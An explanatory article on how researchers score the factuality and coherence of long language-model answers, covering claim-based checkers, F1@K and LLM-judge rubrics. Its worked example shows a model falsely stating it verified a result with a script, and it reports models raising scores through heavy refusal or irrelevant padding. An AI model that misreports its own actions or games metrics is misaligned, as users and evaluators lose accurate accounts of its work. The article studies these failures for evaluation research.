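# Scoring the factuality and coherence of long technical answers from language models, and why the two scores diverge

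## What do factuality and coherence mean for a long technical answer?

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, now answer technical questions at length. A long-form answer runs to several paragraphs or more and makes many separate claims, some of which can be wrong while others are right. *DEER* (2025) is a benchmark for deep research reports, which are long, cited reports that a model writes after searching the web. Its evaluators split two reports into claims by hand and counted 728.

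Researchers and developers often rate long technical answers on two scales, factuality and coherence. Factuality is how well an answer's claims agree with the world. Coherence is how well its parts connect into an ordered, consistent whole. An answer can do well on one scale and badly on the other.

### A water heater in eight claims

Someone wants to know whether a 3 kW heater can bring 200 litres of water from 15 °C to 60 °C within a three-hour period of cheap electricity. A model replies as follows, with numbers added to mark the claims:

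> Water needs about 4.19 kJ per kilogram for each degree of warming (1), and 200 litres weigh about 200 kg (2). Going from 15 °C to 60 °C is a rise of 45 degrees (3), so the job takes 7.8 kWh (4). At 3 kW, heating therefore takes 2.6 hours (5). I confirmed this figure with a short script (6). Heat loss from the tank lengthens the time (7), but three hours are enough (8).

The correct energy requirement is 200 kg × 4.19 kJ/(kg·°C) × 45 °C = 37,710 kJ, or about 10.5 kWh at 3,600 kJ per kWh. A 3 kW heater needs about 3.5 hours to supply this. In three hours it supplies 9 kWh, which leaves the water near 54 °C even if the tank loses no heat. The model also ran no script. Claims 4, 5, 6 and 8 are therefore false, and claim 8 is the one the person asked about.

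The error is hard to see from the wording. Each sentence leads to the next, the units are right, and 7.8 divided by 3 does equal 2.6, but the division starts from a wrong number.

### Factuality, faithfulness and hallucination

Factuality is whether an answer's claims are true, regardless of the sources it cites. Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback Is Not Gold Standard*, asked raters whether a response was factually incorrect "regardless of what the request said". By that test, "the job takes 7.8 kWh" is factually incorrect, and would be even if the person asking had suggested the figure.

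A claim is faithful if it agrees with a given source, even if the source is wrong. If the heater's leaflet misprinted the energy as 7.8 kWh and the answer cited the leaflet for that figure, the claim would be faithful but false. *A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (Liu, Gangal and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of a true reply that is unfaithful. A model receives a passage that places Sherlock Holmes at 221B Baker Street. The user asks where Holmes lives, and the model replies that Holmes is fictional and has no real address. A researcher who works on summaries might call this an error because it contradicts the passage, while one who works on open-ended questions might not.

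Liu and colleagues want evaluators to settle such cases before scoring starts, by stating what counts as true, which part of that truth the model can see, and which source takes precedence when two conflict. Evaluators can then label each claim true, false or unknown. They would check most of the heater answer against ordinary physics, and the claim about the script against the record of what the model did.

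Published work does not always distinguish factuality from faithfulness. *Understanding DeepResearch via Reports* (2025) has a measure called "factuality" that scores how well each cited source supports its claim, which is faithfulness. A report that accurately repeated its sources' mistakes could get full marks. *CompareDR* (2026) handles this better because its checking prompt requires one verdict on whether the cited source supports a claim and another on whether all the available evidence does. This can reveal claims that match their source but are false. Comparing two "factuality" scores therefore requires knowing which of these properties each one measures.

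A hallucination is a plausible statement by a model that is false or has no basis, such as "I confirmed this figure with a short script" when it ran no script. Liu and colleagues trace the term to machine translation, where it meant a translation unrelated to the original sentence. Summarization researchers then applied it to anything the source document did not support, even if it was true. Later it came to cover fluent falsehoods in general. *A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models* (2025) includes both senses. It classifies "Thomas Edison invented the internet" as a factuality hallucination, and a departure from the prompt or the supplied context as a faithfulness hallucination.

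*HalluLens* (Bang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) defines hallucination more narrowly, as output inconsistent with the model's training data or its input. In one example, a model whose knowledge ends in September 2023 names Tokyo as the latest Summer Olympics, although Paris hosted the games in 2024. The answer is wrong but matches what the model learned, so *HalluLens* counts it as a failure of factuality, not a hallucination. *The Case for Repeatable, Open, and Expert-Grounded Hallucination Benchmarks* (2025) uses a broader definition that includes incoherent statements along with false and unverified ones. Under that definition, a single count of hallucinations doesn't distinguish false statements from incoherent ones.

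### Coherence and fluency

*The QCET Taxonomy of Standard Quality Criterion Names and Definitions* (Belz, Mille and Thomson, 2025) defines a coherent text as one whose content hangs together. It says the content must come in a sensible order and its elements must link up, for example through connecting words and clear pronouns, though neither condition is enough alone. The taxonomy lists internal consistency as a separate criterion, but the broader sense of coherence includes it, so a text that contradicts itself is also less coherent in that sense.

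Much of the current wording for coherence comes from a 2005 summarization evaluation, which required that a summary "should not just be a heap of related information". *LLM Judges Can Encode More About Summary Quality Than Their Scores Report* (2026) still uses that sentence in its scoring prompt. The heater answer meets this requirement. Shuffling its sentences would remove most of its coherence without changing whether any of its eight claims is true.

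Fluency is how grammatical and easy to read the sentences are. "Water need 4.19 kJ for warm one kilogram by one degree" is true but not fluent. Fluency is mainly a property of individual sentences and coherence of the whole text, so fluent sentences can still form an incoherent text. Papers also define fluency differently. Belz and colleagues cite one evaluation in which "fluency" meant grammatical form and another in which it meant grammar plus correct logic.

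A summary can score well on one of these qualities and badly on another. In *SummEval*, Fabbri, Kryściński and colleagues (2020) had experts score machine-written news summaries from 1 to 5 on coherence, fluency, relevance and consistency, meaning faithfulness to the article. One summary of an article about a Buckingham Palace guard who slipped on a manhole cover included the garbled claim that the incident "was caught on a manhole cover". It averaged 4.7 for fluency, 2.7 for coherence and 2.0 for consistency. Another summary, with the phrase "caught on camera camera camera", got 1.7 for fluency and 5.0 for consistency. Paid crowd workers rated the two summaries about the same, with average scores between 2.8 and 3.4 for fluency, coherence and consistency.

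Human raters can confuse the criteria even when they have definitions in front of them. Hosking and colleagues showed crowd workers some responses that a model had written for a different prompt. Swapping the prompt makes a response irrelevant, but it doesn't make the response less true or more self-contradictory. The workers still reported more factual errors and more contradictions in these responses. Hosking and colleagues suspect that people first form an overall impression, which then influences each separate judgment. A low factuality rating from a person may therefore partly reflect dislike of the answer.

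### The kinds of claim in a technical answer

Different claims need different checks, and it helps to sort them by where they come from:

- A recalled fact comes from what the model learned in training, such as the heat capacity of water.
- A cited claim points to a source. The heater answer has none, but claim 1 would become one if the model had named an engineering handbook.
- A computed result is a number that comes from a calculation and not from a source.
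- A report of what the model did describes an action, such as running a script or searching a database.
- A conclusion rests on the other claims and usually answers the question.

| Claim | Kind | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Water needs about 4.19 kJ per kg per degree | Recalled fact | True |
| 2. 200 litres weigh about 200 kg | Recalled fact | True |
| 3. The rise is 45 degrees | Computed result | True |
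| 4. The job takes 7.8 kWh | Computed result | False: about 10.5 kWh |
| 5. Heating takes 2.6 hours | Computed result | False: about 3.5 hours |
| 6. A short script confirmed the figure | Report of what the model did | False: no script ran |
| 7. Heat loss lengthens the time | Recalled fact | True |
| 8. Three hours suffice | Conclusion | False: about half an hour short |

*ScientistOne* (2026), a system that carries out research and writes it up, sorts claims in a similar way. Its verifier checks that a numerical claim matches the cited evidence, such as a line in the experiment's log, within a small tolerance. For a citation, a language model judges whether the abstract of the cited work supports the specific assertion. For a statement about method, the verifier checks for overlap with the relevant part of the log.

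The sorting is harder than the table suggests, because you often can't tell from a sentence which kind it is. A model could have recalled "7.8 kWh", copied it from a web page or calculated it, and the text would be the same. ScientistOne's writing component tags each claim with its evidence as it writes, and the verifier drops any claim tagged "unsourced". DEER has to sort claims in finished reports, which have no such tags. Its six types include claims that rely on a citation in an earlier section, and one type is "Unknown Source".

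### Language models as judges

People can't routinely check hundreds of claims per report, so LLM judges now do much of the scoring. An LLM judge is a language model that an evaluator prompts to score another model's output. Its verdict can be a number, but *Security in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) also lists labels, rankings, preferences and written rationales.

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes three common formats for judging answers. A judge can score one answer alone, choose the better of two, or score an answer against a reference supplied by the evaluator. The reference helps most on factual tasks where the judge may lack the knowledge. A judge given the reference "about 3.5 hours, so no" could reject the heater answer without redoing the physics. The guide's sample prompt for scoring one answer alone asks for a single mark from 1 to 10 covering "helpfulness, accuracy,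 and clarity". A mark of 7 for the heater answer would not show which of these qualities earned it.

*What Are We Measuring in NLG?* (Yang, Feldhus and colleagues, 2026) analysed 3,334 papers on text generation from four conferences. Fewer than 1% of papers used LLM judges before 2023, but 46% did in 2025, when 43% used human evaluation. Only 16% of the 2025 papers explicitly checked their judge against people. In 70 papers annotated by hand, judges and people showed moderately high agreement on overall quality, but the median correlations for fluency and coherence were near or below 0.4 (1 would be perfect agreement), with a wide spread. A judge can assess fluency and coherence from the text alone, so its scores can evidently be unreliable even when it has all the evidence.

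### Where the evidence lies

Belz and colleagues sort their 111 quality criteria first by what a rater must look at besides the output. For fluency and coherence, the rater needs only the output. Shimorina and Belz (2021), in *The Human Evaluation Datasheet 1.0*, use factual accuracy as their example of a criterion that needs an outside reference, in this case a source of real-world knowledge. Bang and colleagues likewise say that factuality requires an "oracle" external to the model, and add that people may disagree about what the oracle should be.

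The line between factuality and coherence is not perfectly sharp. In the heater answer, the heat capacity, mass and temperature rise together give 10.5 kWh, which contradicts the answer's own figure of 7.8. A reader can see this only by doing the multiplication and knowing that a kilowatt-hour is 3,600 kJ, which the answer never mentions. Readers can therefore judge coherence largely from the text, but they need some background knowledge to follow the steps.

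Checking factuality requires evidence from outside the text, and even experts do not always look for it. Martin-Boyle, Humphreys and colleagues (2026), in *An Expert Schema for Evaluating Large Language Model Errors*, had ten scientists assess answers about their own papers. The answers came from Mixtral 8x7B, a small, older model. One of the ten noticed invented citation details when reading freely, and eight did when given a checklist of error types. The scientists knew the papers well, but checking an author list or a page number still means looking it up. The heater answer also contains a claim that needs outside evidence. A calculator is enough to refute the 7.8 kWh, the 2.6 hours and the conclusion, but only a record of what the model ran can show that there was no script.

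## How is the factuality of a long answer scored?

Evaluators usually score the factuality of a long answer as the share of its claims that outside evidence supports. They split the answer into atomic claims, which are short statements that each carry one piece of information, and check each claim against the evidence. The method follows *FActScore* (Min, Krishna and colleagues, 2023), which applied it to biographies written by chatbots. *FActScore* scored atomic claims rather than whole sentences because 40% of the sentences in ChatGPT's biographies mixed supported and unsupported information.

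### From text to labels

The method has five steps, shown here on the water-heater answer:

1. Split the answer into claims. Its first sentence yields two, one about heat capacity and one about the weight of 200 litres.
2. Make each claim understandable alone. "The job takes 7.8 kWh" becomes "Heating 200 litres of water from 15 °C to 60 °C takes 7.8 kWh".
3. Retrieve evidence, for example from Wikipedia or a search engine.
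4. Label each claim. A person or an LLM judge decides whether the evidence supports it.
5. Turn the labels into a score for the answer, and average the scores over many answers.

People did much of this work in the original version. Min and colleagues asked three systems for biographies of 183 people who have Wikipedia pages. Freelancers corrected a machine-made list of claims, and other freelancers labelled each claim against Wikipedia, at a cost of about $4 per biography. InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model, scored 42.5%, ChatGPT 58.3%, and Perplexity AI, which searches the web, 71.5%. Those systems are long out of date, but the method caught on because it revealed such differences, which a single true-or-false verdict would have hidden by failing nearly every biography. Min and colleagues also built an automatic version that uses a language model to label the claims, and it estimated the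 human scores with an error below 2%.

The score is based on three assumptions: there is no dispute about whether the source supports a claim, every claim matters equally, and the source does not contradict itself. Biographies checked against Wikipedia fit these assumptions reasonably well, but technical answers fit them less well. For example, in the heater answer, the claim about the heat capacity of water counts as much as the conclusion that three hours are enough.

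### What later methods changed

FActScore checks a biography against only its subject's Wikipedia page, which leaves out a lot. A model's biography of the actor Lanny Flaherty might correctly mention that Taylor Hackford directed *The Devil's Advocate*, but FActScore counts this as an error because Flaherty's page doesn't support it. SAFE, a checker that Wei and colleagues released in 2024, searches Google instead. It also rewrites claims so that they stand alone and discards those it classifies as irrelevant to the question. The same team released LongFact, a set of 2,280 prompts that GPT-4 wrote on 38 topics, which extended testing beyond biographies.

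*How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) compared FActScore and SAFE with people who could use the whole internet. On 786 claims from biographies, FActScore agreed with the people 70% of the time and SAFE 84%. SAFE sends five search queries per claim by default, and it needed 28 minutes and about $0.49 per answer. The paper's own checker tries Wikipedia first and searches Google once for whatever Wikipedia doesn't settle. It reached 89% agreement with fewer searches than SAFE and cost about $0.07 per answer.

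Another problem is deciding which claims to check. *VeriScore* (Song, Kim and Iyyer, 2024) found that SAFE extracted claims that no search can confirm, such as "My grandpa assembled a TV", and claims too obvious to need checking, such as "All My Sons has key themes". SAFE also split one remark about a museum into four overlapping claims, starting with "Longwood House is a place". If every claim has equal weight, a correct remark like this earns credit four times.

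VeriScore extracts only verifiable claims, defined as those that describe a single event or state in the real world with enough detail of time and place to identify it. It skips advice, fiction and opinion. It resolves pronouns using up to three sentences before the current one and one after. Raters preferred its claim lists to SAFE's in 93% of comparisons, but Song and colleagues had asked them to pick the list with the least unverifiable content, which VeriScore was designed to remove.

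Splitting an answer into claims can also lose meaning. In *VERIFACT*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) had annotators examine 451 claims that SAFE's extractor had produced from answers to 14 questions. About 13% were incomplete, and half of those had lost a condition. For example, one answer mentioned that gold could lose 20–50% of its price if demand for gold jewellery disappeared, but the extracted claim left out the condition. The extractor also missed about one link of time or cause per answer. The word "therefore" in the heater answer marks such a link, and a checker that treats the energy and the heating time as separate claims never examines it. VeriFact uses three language models to look for such gaps, then repairs the claims or adds new ones. It produced 19% fewer incomplete claims than the best earlier method, and its repair step reduced missing claims by 37%.

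VeriScore's definitions allow three verdicts on a claim: the evidence supports every part of it, contradicts some part of it, or is inconclusive. When annotators checked 320 claims against search results, they found 55% supported, 42% inconclusive and only 3% contradicted, so Song and colleagues merged the last two groups as "unsupported". *Beyond Precision* (Jafari, Allan and Iyyer, 2026) reports the same imbalance in answers from six models. If an answer has a precision of 55%, then, most of the other 45% of its claims are unconfirmed rather than contradicted.

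### Precision, recall and F1@K

Let T be the number of claims that a checker extracts from an answer, and S the number for which it finds support. Factual precision is the supported share:

P = S / T

Precision alone favours answers that say little. A one-sentence answer with one safe fact gets 100%. Factual recall is the share of the facts an answer should contain that it does contain, but for most questions nobody has a list of those facts. SAFE's authors replaced the list with a target number of supported claims, K. Carnerero-Cano, Pronesti and colleagues (2026), in *FACTCORRECTOR*, write the resulting recall "up to K" and the combined score as follows:

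R_K = min(S / K, 1)

F1@K = 2 × P × R_K / (P + R_K), or 0 if S = 0

F1@K is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, so a low value for either lowers the score. Recall reaches its maximum at K supported claims, and further supported claims don't raise it. VeriScore sets K separately for each type of prompt, using the median number of claims in the answers of all the models under test.

K is easy to compute this way but hard to justify, because it depends on which models are being compared and is the same for a question that needs three facts as for one that needs thirty. Liu and colleagues replaced it with lists of reference facts in FactRBench, a benchmark of 1,096 questions. For 447 questions from Reddit, the facts come from popular human answers. For the other 649, they come from claims that VeriFact confirmed in answers by four language models. Recall is the share of listed facts that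 appear in a new answer. The second kind of list is probably more forgiving, because it leaves out any fact that all four models missed. The models with the highest precision were not always those with the highest recall.

Jafari and colleagues build the list from retrieved documents and give the facts different weights. An LLM judge rates each fact from 1 to 5 for relevance to the question (r) and for salience, meaning how central it is to the topic (s):

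importance = α × (r − 1)/4 + β × (s − 1)/4

Weighted recall is the total importance of the facts the answer covers, divided by the total importance of all the facts on the list. The constants α and β set the balance between relevance and salience. Both are 1 in the example below, which uses invented ratings.

| Reference fact for the heater question | r | s | Importance | Covered by the answer? |
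|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three hours are not enough | 5 | 5 | 2.00 | No |
| The water needs about 10.5 kWh | 5 | 4 | 1.75 | No |
| Water needs 4.19 kJ per kg per degree | 3 | 2 | 0.75 | Yes |

Plain recall is 1/3, or 0.33. Weighted recall is 0.75/4.50, or 0.17, which better reflects how little the answer helps. The weights don't change precision, so a false conclusion lowers it no more than a false aside does.

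Jafari and colleagues conclude that models do much better on precision than on recall. Their results support this for biographies and a mixed set of general prompts, but on LongFact, three of the six models had higher recall than precision. The models were small or inexpensive ones such as GPT-4o-mini, and they covered the few most important facts more reliably than the full list.

### The score of the water-heater answer

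Four of the heater answer's eight claims are true, so a checker that counts all eight and labels them correctly gives a precision of 4/8. Another checker might drop the four false claims before scoring because no web page could confirm them, since three concern this particular tank and one concerns the model's own actions. The precision is then 4/4. Claim 3, the rise of 45 degrees, is also a calculation, but a judge can do that subtraction immediately.

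| | Precision | Recall, K = 8 | F1@8 | F1@4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All eight claims count | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.67 |
| Four claims dropped | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.67 | 1.00 |

The text is the same in both rows. Dropping the four claims and setting K to 4 gives a perfect score to an answer that gets the energy, the time and the conclusion wrong.

Real pipelines can end up near either row, depending on which claims the extractor keeps. If VeriScore keeps the energy claim, it uses the claim as a Google query and gives a language model up to ten results, each with a title, a snippet and a link. The search may find an online calculator or a forum post about another tank, but it is unlikely to find a page with exactly these temperatures and this volume. Without such a page, the claim counts as unsupported. That label is right for 7.8 kWh, but the correct figure of 10.5 kWh would probably get it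 too. So an answer with the right energy, time and conclusion could score no higher than the wrong one.

None of the checkers described so far repeats calculations. The model that assigns the labels may notice an arithmetic error, but its task is to compare claims with search results. The sentence "I confirmed this figure with a short script" is likely to go unchecked. It has much the same form as a statement of personal experience, such as the one about the grandfather's TV, and Song and colleagues' raters objected when SAFE extracted such statements.

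### How much the measurement moves the score

In *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?*, Amatya, Setty and colleagues (2026) tested five published methods for training models to be more factual. They applied each method to Llama-3.1-8B and scored the long answers with VeriScore. None of the methods gave a substantial gain over the untrained model, but some of the training runs were much shorter than the originals, which weakens the evidence against the methods. The choice of evidence, of K and of judge each changed the scores more than any training method did.

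The evidence source greatly affected the score. The untrained model's biographies had a precision of 35% when the checker searched the web and 14% when it used only the person's Wikipedia article. Jafari and colleagues, who also checked this model's biographies against Wikipedia but used their own pipeline, reported 8%. They gave GPT-4o-mini 13% for biographies of 183 people, while Zhao and colleagues gave the larger GPT-4o more than 90% for biographies of the same people. GPT-4o is the better model, but differences in checking probably explain most of the gap.

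Raising K from 5 to 29 lowered the untrained model's F1@K on biographies from 0.44 to 0.33 for the same answers. Claim extraction also varies between runs, with two runs producing identical claim lists for fewer than half of the answers.

An answer can also score high by making true but irrelevant statements. Asked for a biography of the garden designer Diego Suarez, one of the trained models replied that it had no information about him, then described what garden designers do. Its factuality reward, which is close to precision, was 0.93. When Amatya and colleagues removed irrelevant claims, precision fell by 4–7 points on biographies and 11–15 points on general questions for the methods that wrote long answers. These drops are upper limits, because people agreed with only 55% of the removals. In 2023, Min and colleagues had let human labellers mark claims as "irrelevant", and claims marked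 this way lowered the score.

Refusals cause a similar problem. One of the five methods came with a trained model that Amatya and colleagues tested on 500 short questions. Its reported accuracy rose from 2.0% to 5.7%, although its correct answers fell from nine to two. Accuracy rose only because the formula excludes refused questions, and the model declined 93% of them, up from 10%. FActScore's average also excludes refusals, so a precision score should be reported with the refusal rate and the number of claims.

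Two of the researchers labelled 300 claims without seeing VeriScore's verdicts. Where the two gave the same label, they agreed with 97% of VeriScore's acceptances but only 65% of its rejections. The retrieved evidence therefore usually supports the claims VeriScore accepts, but it also adequately supported about a third of those it rejected. On ordinary questions, VeriScore's precision is thus more likely to be too low than too high.

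### How often models are right

The difficulty of the prompts matters at least as much as the checker. Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) assembled 10,156 questions for *FACTORY* and had people revise or reject any that were ambiguous, unanswerable or likely to go out of date. LongFact had no such review, and one of its prompts is about the role of the United States in the Treaty of Tordesillas, which Spain and Portugal signed in 1494, before the United States existed.

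Human annotators then checked claims from 100 sentences per model on each prompt set. The six models included Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-4o, and all could draw on retrieved passages.

| Prompt set | Approximate precision |
|---|---|
| LongFact | Over 90% for most models |
| FactBench, hard prompts | 85% |
| FACTORY, all prompts | 75% |
| FACTORY, hard prompts | 60% |

The often-repeated figure that 40% of the claims in good models' answers are unsupported comes from the last row. It applies to 421 prompts that Chen and colleagues selected because some of the same models had reached only about 50% precision on them. The 25% figure for the whole set is a better guide to hard factual questions, although the researchers had also filtered that set for difficulty, using Llama models. All six models date from 2025 or earlier, and the strongest models of late 2026 may well do better.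 A developer's figure for a newer model is comparable with these only if the prompts, evidence and treatment of refusals are the same.

Longer answers contain a somewhat larger share of errors. Zhao and colleagues asked GPT-4o for biographies of different lengths and found that precision fell from 94.5% at 100 words to 90.5% at 500. For descriptions of things other than people, it fell from 98.1% to 96.9%. This is more likely because the model runs out of facts it can state reliably than because early errors lead to later ones. Precision fell faster when the model kept writing about one topic than when it moved between several. When the researchers put a false date in the first sentence and let the model continue, the rest of the biography was about as accurate as it was without the false date (91.2% against 90.8%).

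Models can also get a fact right in a short answer and wrong in a long one. In *The Curious Case of Factual (Mis)Alignment between LLMs' Short- and Long-Form Answers*, Obaid ul Islam, Lauscher and Glavaš (2025) asked 16 small models 3,000 factual questions, first one at a time and then in groups of five. For 73–78% of the facts, a model was right both times or wrong both times, and most models were wrong both times more often than they were right both times. In the remaining cases, the short answer was usually the correct one. Accuracy in the long answers fell from 51% for the first fact requested to 30% for the fifth. These models had at most 12 billion parameters, so the percentages are weak evidence about leading systems, but they are a reason not to infer the factuality of long answers from a test with short ones.

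Obaid ul Islam and colleagues also found that correct answers tend to follow correct ones and errors tend to follow errors, which they take as a sign that mistakes cascade. The pattern could equally arise because a model knows some topics better than others. Zhao and colleagues tested for a cascade more directly by planting an error, and found almost no cascade, though in a much stronger model.

### When experts check the claims

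Every accuracy figure for a checker depends on human labels, which are less reliable than they seem for research-level claims. In *DeepFact*, Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) asked specialists with PhD-level knowledge to check deep research reports on questions from their own fields. A quarter of the claims were hidden tests whose answers the researchers already knew. Working alone, the specialists labelled 87 of these 143 claims (60.8%) correctly. Because 120 of them contained a planted error, someone who rejected every claim would have scored 84%. The specialists must have accepted at least 33 of the planted errors.

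Huang and colleagues then had the experts settle disagreements with an AI checker. The checker went through the same claims and had to submit evidence wherever it disagreed with the current label, and the expert decided which side had the better case. After the solo round and three rounds of this auditing, each with a stronger checker, accuracy on the hidden claims was 90.9%. A second look alone doesn't seem to explain the gain, because the expert never arrived at the right label where both the expert and the checker had been wrong. In one comparison, experts adopted a correct verdict from the checker on 22% of the hidden claims and a wrong one on 3%.

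The standard checkers SAFE and VeriScore agreed with the audited labels on only 55.9% and 52.5% of the test claims, respectively. Roughly 60% of the test claims are supported, so a checker that accepted every claim would have beaten both. Again, their main fault was rejecting too many claims. SAFE recognised 41% of the supported claims and VeriScore 37%, because the evidence for a research claim is often spread through a paper and seldom fits in a search snippet. Checking only the citations is a common alternative, but it skips uncited claims and accepts any false claim that the cited source also makes.

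Huang and colleagues' own checker retrieves whole documents, summarises them and generates follow-up questions about the details. Its accuracy was 83.4% with GPT-4.1 and 87.2% with GPT-5. It may have had an advantage, because two of the three checkers whose objections influenced the labels were versions of it. With GPT-4.1 it costs about $1.16 per claim, or about $350 for a report with 300 claims. Checking related claims in groups of ten cuts the cost to $0.21 per claim but lowers accuracy to 76.3%.

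Apart from the planted errors, 27% of the test claims were unsupported. The researchers had picked important and risky claims, so the share across whole reports is probably lower. Their checker can only compare claims with published work and cannot run experiments or simulations, so a new result that a model calculated for its report can remain unsupported even when it is correct.

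## How is the coherence of a long answer scored?

Evaluators score coherence in three main ways. Most often they ask an LLM judge for a rating, such as 4 out of 5. An older approach traces how a text's sentences connect through the things they mention and through relations such as cause and contrast. The third computes a single distance between a large collection of model-written texts and a collection of human-written ones. None of these methods is designed to check whether claims are true, although the wording of a judge's prompt can unintentionally lead the judge to consider truth.

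### Ratings from an LLM judge

G-Eval, a commonly used method from 2023, gives the judge a definition of coherence, a list of steps for applying it, and the text. The definition comes from the 2005 Document Understanding Conference (DUC) and requires a summary to be well organised and to build from sentence to sentence, rather than being just a "heap of related information". A language model writes the steps once, and the evaluator reuses them for every text.

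The judge then rates the text from 1 to 5. G-Eval doesn't simply take the rating that the judge finds most likely. It weights every possible rating by the probability p that the judge assigns to it:

score = 1 × p(1) + 2 × p(2) + 3 × p(3) + 4 × p(4) + 5 × p(5)

Suppose a judge gives the heater answer a probability of 0.1 for a rating of 3, 0.4 for a 4 and 0.5 for a 5. The score is 0.3 + 1.6 + 2.5 = 4.4. Two texts that would both have received a 5 can therefore get different scores.

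The original prompt was written for news summaries, but researchers now use it more widely. In *LFQA-HP-1M*, Jahan, Iqbal and Ray Choudhury (2026) applied G-Eval to long answers, defining coherence as how logically and cohesively an answer is organised. They also scored eight other qualities and fitted a simple statistical model to predict which of two answers people preferred. Coherence got the largest weight, 0.59, compared with 0.41 for completeness and 0.05 for factuality.

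I wouldn't read much into the exact weights. The nine scores probably overlap too much for the model to separate their effects. Relevance, for example, got −0.31, which taken literally means people prefer less relevant answers. The factuality scores came from VeriScore, and its errors would push the factuality weight towards zero. The whole model picked the preferred answer 68% of the time.

### What the prompts count as coherence

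"Coherence" can mean good order and flow, the absence of self-contradiction, or valid reasoning, and prompts differ in which of these they include. The DUC definition covers order and flow. The judge prompt in *Coherence-Aware Distributional Evaluation of Open-Ended Text Generation* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) covers logical consistency, flow and "overall quality", and puts self-contradictory writing at the bottom of the scale. In *Agenda-based Narrative Extraction* (Keith-Norambuena, Rojas-Córdova and colleagues, 2026), judges rated sequences of news articles on logical flow, consistent themes, a reasonable timeline and completeness. Completeness is closer to factual recall than to flow, because a sequence can lose marks for leaving out part of the story.

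*Persona Vectors*, a 2025 paper on measuring and controlling character traits in language models, scores coherence from 0 to 100 with a rubric that contradicts itself. To score 100, an answer must show that the model understood the question and must contain "no hallucinations or other signs of confusion". But a note at the end of the rubric excludes correctness and logic from the rating, and adds that "an answer that is completely incorrect could still score 100".

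Razdan and Balamurugan (2026), in *When a Conceptor Complement Becomes Gain*, ran into this problem while testing a way to change a model's behaviour by editing its internal activity. One of the behaviours was hallucination, so a coherence score that penalised hallucination partly measured what they were trying to change. One of their questions was about the mating habits of the Pacific Tree Octopus, an animal that doesn't exist. If a model replies with a fluent account of invented habits, the judge should deduct marks under the definition of 100 but not under the closing note.

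Razdan and Balamurugan then rescored 960 saved answers with a new prompt that includes the instruction "Do not penalize factual hallucinations merely because they are factually wrong." Contradictions and disconnected sentences still lower the score. With this prompt, 872 of the answers (91%) got 100. Even on the hallucination questions, 54 of the smallest model's 80 answers got full marks. They also replaced the judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash, with DeepSeek-V4-Pro, so comparing the old and new scores can't show how much the wording alone matters. The new prompt removes the contradiction, but its scores are of little use for ranking answers because about nine in ten get the maximum.

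| Prompt | Scale | Main criteria | Self-contradiction | False claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| G-Eval | 1–5 | Organisation, build-up between sentences | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |
| Liu and colleagues | 0–10 | Logical consistency, flow, overall quality | Lowers the score | Not mentioned |
| Keith-Norambuena and colleagues | 1–10 | Logical flow, themes, timeline, completeness | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |
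| *Persona Vectors* | 0–100 | Understanding of the question, no confusion | Not mentioned | Both penalised and excused |
| Razdan and Balamurugan | 0–100 | Clear, connected train of thought | Lowers the score | Excused |

The water-heater answer would probably score near the top under most of these prompts. Its steps come in a sensible order, "so" and "therefore" connect them, and the last sentence answers the question. Its score under the *Persona Vectors* rubric would depend on whether the judge detected the false claims and which of the two instructions it followed. It might get only a 7 under Keith-Norambuena and colleagues' prompt, because that prompt includes a note that most texts should score between 4 and 7.

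A strict judge could also mark down the energy figure as a self-contradiction, but only if it redid the multiplication. None of the five prompts includes an instruction to check calculations. Several of them use the word "logical", but checking whether a conclusion follows from its premises is a separate task.

### Links between sentences

Researchers modelled coherence long before LLM judges existed. The best-known early model is the entity grid, which Barzilay and Lapata described in 2008. It is a table with a row for each sentence and a column for each person or thing in the text, and it shows which people and things carry over from one sentence to the next. In a coherent text, they tend to recur in regular patterns.

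Other models use discourse relations, such as one sentence giving the reason for another or an example of it. Fewer researchers built such models, mainly because early software was poor at recognising the relations.

Each approach misses links that the other finds. *Joint Modeling of Entities and Discourse Relations for Coherence Assessment* (Liu and Strube, 2025) illustrates this with a four-sentence story about a man named John who can't get to the airport because of a strike. The second and third sentences share no noun, but the third gives an instance of what the second describes. If the last sentence named Maria instead of John, the cause-and-result relation might still hold, but the reader would lose track of who the story is about.

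Liu and Strube therefore combine the two. Their software links two sentences if they share a noun or refer to the same thing, and links neighbouring sentences if a discourse relation holds between them. A neural network reads the sentences together with these links and labels the text as low, medium or high in coherence. A second version lists the links in a language model's prompt. Using both kinds of link gave better results than strong earlier methods on three sets of texts, which included emails, reviews, machine-written stories and student essays.

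A hand analysis of the heater answer gives these main links:

| Sentences | Link | Signal in the text |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | Shared noun | "degree" |
| 2 and 3 | Result | "therefore" |
| 3 and 4 | Same thing mentioned again | "this figure", meaning 2.6 hours |
| 3 and 5 | Shared noun | "hours" |

The text is well connected, and the links don't depend on the numbers. All four would be the same if the answer had given 10.5 kWh and 3.5 hours and concluded that three hours are not enough. The neural network also takes the sentences as input, so its label could in principle change, but training on coherence ratings and essay grades is unlikely to teach it arithmetic.

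### Distances between collections of texts

CHORD, the measure that Liu, Zhu and colleagues introduced in their 2026 paper, doesn't score individual answers. It takes a collection of model-written texts and a collection of human-written ones, and it works in three steps:

1. Put each text into a fixed prompt that ends "considering its coherence and ordering of its ideas, means in one word:".
2. Run a language model on the prompt, but don't let it write the word. Record its hidden state at the end of the prompt instead. This is a list of 5,120 numbers that the model has computed from the text and would use to choose its next word.
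3. Compare the two collections of lists.

The comparison uses a similarity k between any two lists a and b:

k(a, b) = exp(−‖a − b‖² / (2σ²))

This equals 1 for identical lists and falls towards 0 as they move apart. The constant σ sets how quickly it falls, and Liu and colleagues fix it at the typical distance between human texts. The final score is

distance = (average k among model texts) + (average k among human texts) − 2 × (average k between the two groups)

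If the average similarity is 0.6 within each group and 0.5 between the groups, the distance is 0.2. A distance near 0 means the model's texts are about as similar to human texts as human texts are to each other.

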